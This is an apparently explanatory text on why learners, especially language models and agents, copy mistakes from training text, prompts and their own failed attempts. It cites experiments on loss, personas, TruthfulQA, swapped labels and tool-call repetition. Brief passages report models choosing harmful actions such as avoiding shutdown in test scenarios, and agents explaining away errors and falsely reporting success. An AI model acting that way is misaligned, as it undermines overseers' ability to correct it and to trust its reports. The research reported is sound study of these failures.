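Here *S* is the lead of red draws over green, scaled down as the total number of draws grows. *A* is 1 if the other player guessed red and −1 if he guessed green. The parameters β and γ measure how strongly she responds to *S* and *A*, respectively.

With the values that best fit the experiment, a player who has seen 42 red draws and 38 green ones chooses red 73% of the time if the other player guessed red, and 42% if he guessed green. After 56 red draws and 24 green ones, the figures are 96% and 88%. She relies on others mainly when she is likely to make a mistake herself. This works because the other players have usually looked at the draws too. If everyone relied only on each other's guesses, the group would learn nothing from the draws.

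The benefit of a larger group also depends on what its members can see. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when people saw everyone's draws and guesses. They did no better when people saw everyone's guesses but only their own draws, although the larger groups had twice as much information between them.

People sometimes copy too little and sometimes too much. Agranov and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which participants guessed in turn and relied on their own information more often than they should have. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which people chose in groups of four, after seeing the choices of earlier groups. Participants treated the choices within a group as separate pieces of evidence, even though its members had all copied the same predecessors. They would have done much better to ignore those choices.

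## Why text prediction reproduces the mistakes in the text

The cost rule describes a learner who loses something when a task goes wrong, but a language model in pretraining is scored only on how well it predicts existing text. Where writers tend to make a mistake, the model scores better by predicting that mistake.

### The training loss

Pretraining reduces the model's average loss. At each point in the text, the loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

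Suppose that in some context 30% of writers give a wrong answer and 70% give the right one. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of *q* and the right answer the rest, its average loss is:

*L*(*q*) = −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this function is −0.3/*q* + 0.7/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.3, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that gave the wrong answer a probability of only 1% would be a better source of correct answers, but its loss would be 1.39.

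The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If a continuation *x* follows with frequency *p*(*x*) and the model gives it probability *q*(*x*), the average loss is:

Σ *p*(*x*) ln(1/*p*(*x*)) + Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

The first sum depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is never negative, and is zero only when *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every continuation. The best possible predictor therefore gives each mistake exactly the probability with which writers make it. Better prediction means more faithful copying of errors, not fewer errors. (A developer can have the model always output its most probable answer, but it will then repeat any mistake that most writers make.)

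Correct answers might still have an advantage, because they follow rules that a model can learn, while random slips are hard to predict. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models and maths problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

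When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability and spread the rest over all the errors that could have occurred. When the errors came from one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. The model also favoured the false solution more often when more of the solutions followed the false rule, on 72% of problems when 60% did and on 90% when 80% did.

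These models filtered out some random errors, which behave like independent errors, but almost none of the errors that followed a consistent false rule, which behave like a shared error. The one exception was a false rule of a different design, which the models partly filtered out, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, which may have other ways to check a claim, such as comparing it with related facts.

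### Why one mistake leads to another

The text that a model has read so far contains clues about the writer. Suppose 80% of authors are careful and get 2% of their statements wrong, while the other 20% are careless and get 30% wrong. Before reading anything, a good predictor expects an error with this probability:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076

Now suppose the first statement is wrong. Careless authors produce 0.06 of the 0.076, so the probability that this author is careless rises from 20% to 79%. The probability that the next statement is wrong becomes:

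0.79 × 0.30 + 0.21 × 0.02 ≈ 0.24

| Text so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 7.6% |
| One error | 79% | 24.1% |
| Two errors | 98% | 29.5% |
| Ten correct statements | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Ten correct statements, then one error | 11% | 5.2% |

*Calculated on the assumption that each author's errors are independent of one another.*

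The calculation uses Bayes' rule, like the model of children's copying. But while a child who decides that a demonstrator is unreliable has a reason to copy less, a text predictor that infers an unreliable author has to produce more mistakes, because that is what such an author would write next.

### Evidence that models infer an author's traits

Chess offers a clean test because every player has a rating. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human games, without giving it the ratings. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method was 69.3% accurate on an untrained model.

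Karvonen then had the model play against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. It won about 70% of games from the normal starting position, but only 17% when games began with 20 random moves. Random moves look like the work of very poor players, so the model may have been predicting more poor moves. The positions were also unfamiliar, which alone could explain the drop. To test this, Karvonen calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between games by strong and weak players, and added it while the model played. Its win rate after random openings rose to 43%, so it evidently could play better in those positions than it had been.

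For ordinary text, the evidence is weaker. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors into more and less truthful "personas". They fine-tuned an early assistant, Alpaca, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Human graders then rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same collection as truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%. On a second collection, however, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Part of the first gain may have come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often correct in that collection.

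Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic from several labelled authors, some of whom usually gave the operators false meanings. When each author was consistently reliable or unreliable, the models imitated that reliability even on an operator they had never seen the author use. When each author was right about different operators, the models' answers showed no clear pattern.

A classifier could also recover the true answer from the model's internal activity more than 90% of the time, even when the equation's author was unreliable. A model can apparently represent the true answer while predicting a false one. Calling a model's copying overimitation requires this sort of evidence, although here it comes from a toy model whose training text named the author of every equation.

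Models may also draw such inferences from their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple steps and found that earlier errors in the context made further errors more likely. Hiding all but the most recent steps improved performance. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect persisted in larger models but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. The author mixture would predict both this effect and errors caused by wrong examples in a prompt, but earlier mistakes could also mislead a model in other ways.

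Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to AI assistants. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. In its summary of this account, Anthropic is confident that it describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will still hold for models with longer and more intensive training after pretraining.

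### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Knowing that an author is careful does little to rule out a misconception that careful authors share. The best-known test for such errors is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the largest version of GPT-3, the main model tested, replied that you may develop arthritis.

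The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
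| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 63% | 21% |

*Share of answers that human graders judged true, informative or both, from Lin and colleagues.*

Part of the decline comes from the scoring. An answer counted as true if it said nothing false, so "no comment" scored as well as a correct explanation. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed with model size. The prompt encouraging truthfulness also worked largely by making the model less informative. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

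But evasive answers don't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so they weren't worse at answering questions in general.

The choice of questions could also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers discarded some draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered that model's score. However, a separate family of models not used in the selection showed the same pattern. Most likely, larger models had learned popular misconceptions better, as the loss argument predicts.

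These results are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2022, several newer models were improving with size again, at least among the largest versions. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, and without that training the model still got worse with size. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, and Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily in favour of scientific sources.

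The improvement therefore seems to have come from changes to the text and the later training, not from size alone. Current assistants go through much more of this later training, so the 2021 scores are weak evidence of how often these assistants repeat misconceptions. The questions have also been public for years, so a high score today might partly reflect answers in the model's training data.

### False answers that nobody wrote

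Models can also produce falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The model had learned how birthdays are written but not the date of Kalai's, and presumably no one had written down any of those three dates as Kalai's birthday.

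Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every statement in the text were true. Their argument compares producing statements with sorting them. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A language model can sort them by accepting those to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If it gets a share *m* of the mixture wrong, the rate at which it produces errors is at least:

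2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |*E*| is the number that are erroneous. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives a 70% probability, for example, are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce its loss.

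Suppose a model has no information about 20% of the birthdays people might ask about. It can only guess whether a statement about one of those birthdays is true, so it misjudges half of those statements and *m* is about 0.1. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, which makes the second term tiny. A calibrated model will therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

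A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", but that would make it a poor predictor of text in which people state birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to correct the errors because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing.

More text has opposite effects on the two kinds of falsehood. If a person's correct birthday appears often enough, the model can learn it and stop guessing, but the more often a misconception appears, the better the model learns to repeat it.

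### Where cognitive biases come from

People's judgements also contain systematic biases. They may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although both rates describe the same outcome. Language models show similar biases, which could come from pretraining or from fine-tuning examples.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these sources by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, three times per combination, and measured 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

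Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the models neatly. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other people had fine-tuned.

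Pretraining thus appears to influence which biases a model has more than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning still matters, because some biases barely registered before it. One measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo.

The study does not show that the models copied these biases from biased human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in their design as well as their training text, so the text may not explain all of the difference between them. On two measures, fine-tuned OLMo was biased in the opposite direction from people, which is hard to explain as simple copying.

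### Filtering and labelling the text

Models reproduce flaws in their training text, so developers often try to remove the worst text before pretraining. Filtering works best for flaws that a program can recognise, such as abusive language. A widely shared factual error is harder to filter out because it looks like any other statement, and the developer needs an independent way to know it is false.

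Filtering also removes useful information. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of question.

Another approach is to keep the bad text but label it. A label identifies which kind of author in the mixture is writing, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Developers can then ask for text with the good label. Li and colleagues tested a method that marks each passage as toxic or non-toxic. The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 41 to 19 out of 100 on one test, but only from 31 to 30 on another.

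Their main experiment went further and added bad text without labels. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
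| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |

*Toxicity of the models' output on the first of the two tests, from Li and colleagues.*

The toxic text made the untreated model worse, but it made all of these methods work better. The improvement was largest for steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity, though it shrank when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, which probably made it easier to suppress without affecting anything else. These were small models, and toxic language is easier to recognise than a false belief, so the result may not apply to factual errors.

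Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI systems, much of which describes machines that deceive people or seize power. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of this text. Each model then acted as an AI assistant in thousands of imagined situations and chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown.

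A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the rate to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The stories covered situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no stories.

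Adding stories about badly behaved AI instead raised the rate from 45% to 51%. But after all the models went through the same later training, the model trained on the extra stories chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, as with toxicity. Some other ways of adding the bad stories, however, left the model worse even after later training.

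## How language models copy false examples in their prompt

Suppose a prompt lists forty film reviews and labels every favourable one "negative" and every hostile one "positive". A language model that classifies reviews well without examples will often mislabel the next one too. It is still producing likely continuations, and text that already contains many mistakes is likely to contain more.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) measured this on 14 collections of short texts, such as tweets and financial news, that models had to sort into categories. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters and put up to 40 labelled examples in each prompt. In the main condition, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every text in a category carried the same wrong label. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, averaged 66% accuracy with correct labels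 and 37% with swapped ones.

On tasks with more than two categories, GPT-J chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often with 40 wrong examples as it had at the start. If it had lost accuracy because the labels confused it, its mistakes should have been random.

Language models can also copy flaws in computer code. Halawi and colleagues cite earlier work on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, which was more likely to write poor or insecure code when its prompt contained such code. They suggest that the model learns too much from the prompt, picking up the programmer's habitual mistakes along with the program's purpose. An inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a function produces a prompt much like one with swapped labels.

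### Random labels and swapped labels

Two studies seem to disagree about how much the labels in a prompt's examples matter. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that models often did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones, which suggested that examples mainly show a model the format of the task and the possible answers. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that models follow flipped labels, and larger models follow them more than smaller ones.

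Random labels are a much weaker test, however. With two categories, about half of them are correct, and the wrong ones follow no rule that a model could pick up. Swapped labels are all wrong and follow a simple rule. Halawi and colleagues compared several kinds of label on GPT-J, with 40 examples in each prompt:

| Labels in the prompt | Loss of accuracy compared with correct labels |
|---|---|
| All swapped | 28 points |
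| Random | 15 points |
| Half correct, half swapped | 12 points |

Random labels harmed GPT-J about half as much as swapped ones. This matches the contrast Krestnikov found between random and consistent errors in training text. The choice of model matters too, since Min's own results also showed that correct labels had a large effect on GPT-J.

To follow swapped labels, a model has to work out the reversed rule and apply it despite what it learned in pretraining. A small model that keeps giving the usual labels may have failed to pick up the rule. Larger models are generally better at learning from a prompt, even when its examples are wrong.

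### Where the copying happens inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers that the model keeps for every token, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a score for each possible next token. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the "logit lens", which applies this final conversion early:

scores at layer ℓ = *W* × Norm(*h*ₗ)

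Here *h*ₗ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, Norm rescales it, and *W* is the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. The result is roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. Accuracy then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the "critical layer", continuing to improve with correct examples but falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with swapped labels than running the whole model.

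Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", although it has nothing to do with written reasoning. They found it in all 11 models, but its size varied a great deal:

| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

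*Average accuracy with swapped labels, from Halawi and colleagues.*

Stopping early had a large benefit only in GPT-J, and in GPT-NeoX the benefit was within the margin of error. Even in GPT-J, it recovered only about 10 of the 28 points lost to swapped labels. The middle layers evidently contain some information about the right answer that the final answer does not reflect. This is part of the evidence we would need to call the copying overimitation, but it falls well short of showing that the model represented the right answer internally each time.

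The table also points to the attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers already knew of "induction heads", which help a model continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that similarly make wrong labels from the examples more likely. In a toy task, the prompt labelled "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the model reached "beet", certain heads drew on the "sport" labels of the other vegetables.

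They scored each head by how selectively it did this:

score = (attention to labels of the same kind of item) − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

Halawi and colleagues then set the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped. Since they had chosen the heads using only the toy task, these "false induction heads" seem to copy labels across a range of tasks.

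These heads are only part of the mechanism, because about 60% of the gap remained after they were removed. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads reduced the gap by an average of 15%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the removal method, since setting a head to zero can disrupt the rest of the model.

### Copying a rule instead of an answer

False induction heads copy a label that is already in the prompt, but models can also extend a mistake to new cases. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed six models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then gave them a new sum. They kept the answer that fitted the pattern out of the examples, so a model could not succeed by copying a number.

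All six models learned to add the extra 1, and did so more reliably with more examples. With eight examples, two of the newer models, Llama 3 and Phi-4, did it almost perfectly.

To find out how language models copy false examples, Ye and colleagues ran the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on ordinary and off-by-one sums. They then replaced the output of individual attention heads in the off-by-one run with the output of the same heads in the ordinary run. If the answer to 3 + 3 moved from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped to add the 1.

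The heads they found work in sequence. At each false answer in the examples, some heads take information from the preceding equals sign, where the model was about to predict the true sum. Ye and colleagues infer that these heads register the difference between the expected answer and the printed one. At the last equals sign in the prompt, other heads retrieve this difference and each apply part of it to the new sum. For example, one raises the score of the next number up, while another raises the scores of all larger digits.

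With 16 examples, Gemma 2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six attention heads, it gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

A model can therefore do more than copy false labels. If the mistakes in a prompt are systematic, it can also infer the rule behind them and apply that rule to new problems.

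This also makes it harder to tell when a model is going wrong. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in base-8 addition, where answers that look false in ordinary arithmetic are correct. A prompt containing 2 + 2 = 5 could come from a user who made a mistake or one who wants unusual arithmetic. A child who watches an adult tap a box faces a similar ambiguity.

### Correct examples in the wrong place

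A correct example can also mislead a model. Some agents (models that act by calling software tools) save procedures that have worked and add the relevant ones to the prompt. In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on tasks that resembled an earlier success but needed a different tool. They measured how far the model's score for the wrong tool exceeded its score for the best alternative. The margin was 7.3 with no stored procedures and 10.7 with two. It fell to 2.3 when each procedure also included guidance on when to use it and when to avoid it.

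Stored successes still helped overall. On a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 63% of tasks without them and 66% with them. Adding the conditions raised this to 76%. The conditions helped a much larger model less, raising its success rate from 53% to 55%.

### A model's own mistakes

Models also add text to their own prompts, and some of it is wrong. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had GPT-3.5 write five worked examples for each school maths problem before solving it. Among the problems they inspected, all five examples were correct for 13 of the 20 that GPT-3.5 got right but only 2 of the 20 it got wrong. The bad examples may have caused some of the wrong answers, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain both.

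Agents give a cleaner test. When a tool call fails, the software that runs the agent normally adds the call and its error message to the prompt and has the model continue. Developers expect this to make the model less likely to repeat the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested that expectation in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Gumaan defines the "corrective gain" of a failure record as:

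*G* = ln π(*a* | *C*) − ln π(*a* | *C* + *a* + *error*)

Here π(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes call *a* after context *C*. The second term is the same probability after the software has added the failed call and its error message to the context. If *G* is positive, this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as developers intend, and if *G* is negative, more likely.

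Gumaan gave every model the same mistakes by adding typical errors to correct calls, such as a missing detail or a date in the wrong format. The gain was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 for a whole call, or about −1.03 per token, so the record made each token in the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The share after the attempt varied widely between models, reaching 0.88 in the smallest but only 0.25 in one with 1.2 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most probable token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, although two of the six models never did.

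To test whether small models repeat failed calls because they do not understand error messages, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply confirming only that the system had recorded the call. With this reply, the call's exact text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message itself made repetition slightly more likely in this test and slightly less likely in another, where the models had to repair short programs. The models may have learned something from the message, but the text of the failed call influenced them far more.

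The record also made the correct call more likely, because that call usually shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

The problem was milder in larger models of the same family. A line fitted to the six results suggests that the gain would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan warns against relying on it, and evidence from larger models is a better guide.

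### Larger models and models that reason

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested much larger models than Gumaan's on the long task of keeping a running total. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then got one word per turn and added its number to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors could not lower the score just by carrying forward.

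Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Greater size therefore solved the problem of keeping track of a long conversation, but it did not stop the models' earlier mistakes from leading to new ones.

Reasoning made more difference. When the Qwen3 models were set to write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. The experiment does not distinguish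 between these explanations.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that it also matters who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui inserted the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either into the user's message or into the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The measure of the difference is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 errors in a user's message would recover from about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

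These errors were planted, and the effect was less dramatic with naturally occurring ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. So in most cases the models may not have known enough to correct the mistake, whoever seemed to have made it.

Models can also benefit from seeing their own past actions. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models from 2024 on games and puzzles. The models tended to repeat actions, which was disastrous in an Atari shooting game where holding down the fire button releases only one shot. Still, they usually scored better when the prompt included their earlier actions.

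Current models can make good use of a failed attempt. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 40 simulated robot tasks, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a key turns only anticlockwise. In another, a card is too thin to pick up from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of a board first. GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of the tasks on its first attempt and 87% within three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 48% and 83%. In 87% of its successful first attempts, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake and then corrected it.

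Models that kept the record of their failed attempts consistently did better than fresh copies that started without it. Gumaan's results would suggest the opposite for small models. The tasks favour keeping a record, because the obvious approach always fails and the failure contains the clue. The result therefore shows only that the information in the record outweighed the pull towards repetition, not that the pull has disappeared in these models. The models still had trouble with less obvious mistakes. They often noticed that something looked wrong, explained it away and reported success.

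### Which remedies worked

If the text of a failed call causes most of the repetition, a clearer error message should do little to reduce it. Gumaan found that shortening the message or adding a hint about the correct format made no measurable difference. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help either. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well.

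Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 tasks on its own, under several arrangements:

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt keeps the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The software deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% |
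| The prompt keeps the call, but software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| A description replaces the call, and software blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

*Results from Gumaan.*

The model repeated its mistakes most often when the software deleted the attempt. The model always chose the most probable token, so once the original prompt was restored, the model usually made the original mistake again. A model that chooses its tokens partly at random would be less prone to this.

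Less repetition did not lead to more success. Blocking repeats stopped the model from wasting attempts on the same call, but the model still had to find a better one. Only the instruction not to repeat raised the success rate, although it did not clearly reduce repetition. Gumaan has no explanation for this, and with 24 tasks the result may not replicate.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes the case for deleting failed attempts. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀, and each later attempt, made with the failure still in the prompt, succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is:

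1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

One company reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the agent should have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula fits the reported figures if *p*₁, the chance of success on each attempt after a failure, is only 11.3%. Yang concludes that the failed attempts had contaminated the prompt.

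The close fit is weak evidence, because Yang calculated *p*₁ from the same figure that the formula is supposed to explain. A simpler explanation is that the problems left after the first attempt were the hard ones. Yang's own comparison supports this. Another coding agent, which started afresh each time, solved 33% of problems on its first attempt and 50% within five. It would have solved 87% within five if every attempt at every problem had the same 33% chance of success. Its retries also did much worse than expected, even though its prompt contained no failed attempts.

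A compromise is to return the model to an earlier point in its attempt, which keeps the steps that went well and drops the mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model that operates a computer. On tasks the model had failed, going back partway made better use of each retry than starting over. However, a person or another model first has to find where the attempt went wrong.

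In the running-total task, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that asking models to check their own work helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the prompt and sometimes contained errors of their own. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error was a much simpler intervention and worked better, shrinking the blind spot by 89.3% in Tsui's tests. A plausible reason is that the models learned to predict human text, in which "wait" often comes before a correction. Tsui also counted words like "wait" in the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. In five common collections of ordinary answers, more than half of the examples contained none, while the typical example in two large collections of written reasoning contained between 30 and 170. People usually publish their finished answers without the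 mistakes they corrected along the way, so a model trained on those answers has few corrections to imitate.

Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76%. This may overstate the benefit in practice, because Tsui measured it on planted errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also planted errors in worked solutions and trained models to correct them. The models learned to correct errors like the planted ones, but they did not reliably correct their own.

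## Learning actions from recorded demonstrations

A robot's mistakes change the situation it faces next, much as a language model's mistakes stay in its prompt. If a self-driving car turns slightly too far, its camera shows a view that the demonstrator may never have seen. For this and other reasons, a robot that learns from recordings can fail even when every demonstration was perfect.

In behavioural cloning, the recording is a long list of observations *x*, such as camera images, each paired with the demonstrator's action *a*. Training adjusts a network to minimise:

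Σ −ln π(*a* | *x*)

Here π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the network assigns to action *a* after observation *x*. The trained network is a "policy", a rule for choosing actions, and the developer uses it to control the robot.

Learning actions from recorded demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining and has a similar weakness. The data record what the demonstrator did but not why. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the image also contains shadows, parked cars and the dashboard, and nothing marks the pedestrian as the reason.

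### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

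Suppose the recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds. The light lags the pedal by one frame, so it is off in the first braking frame and still on in the first frame after she releases the pedal. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is therefore wrong in 2 of every 600 frames. A policy that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them in all sorts of positions and weather, so it will probably make more mistakes on the recordings, and training will favour the policy that relies on the light.

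On the road, the light depends on the policy's own actions. It is off at the start, so the policy does not brake, and the light stays off. One of the two frames the policy got wrong was the most important one, when the driver had to start braking.

This error is called causal confusion because the policy treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. More information made the policy worse because training could reduce the loss more easily by relying on a pattern that holds only while a person is driving. Testing the policy on more recordings would not reveal the problem, since a person was driving in those too.

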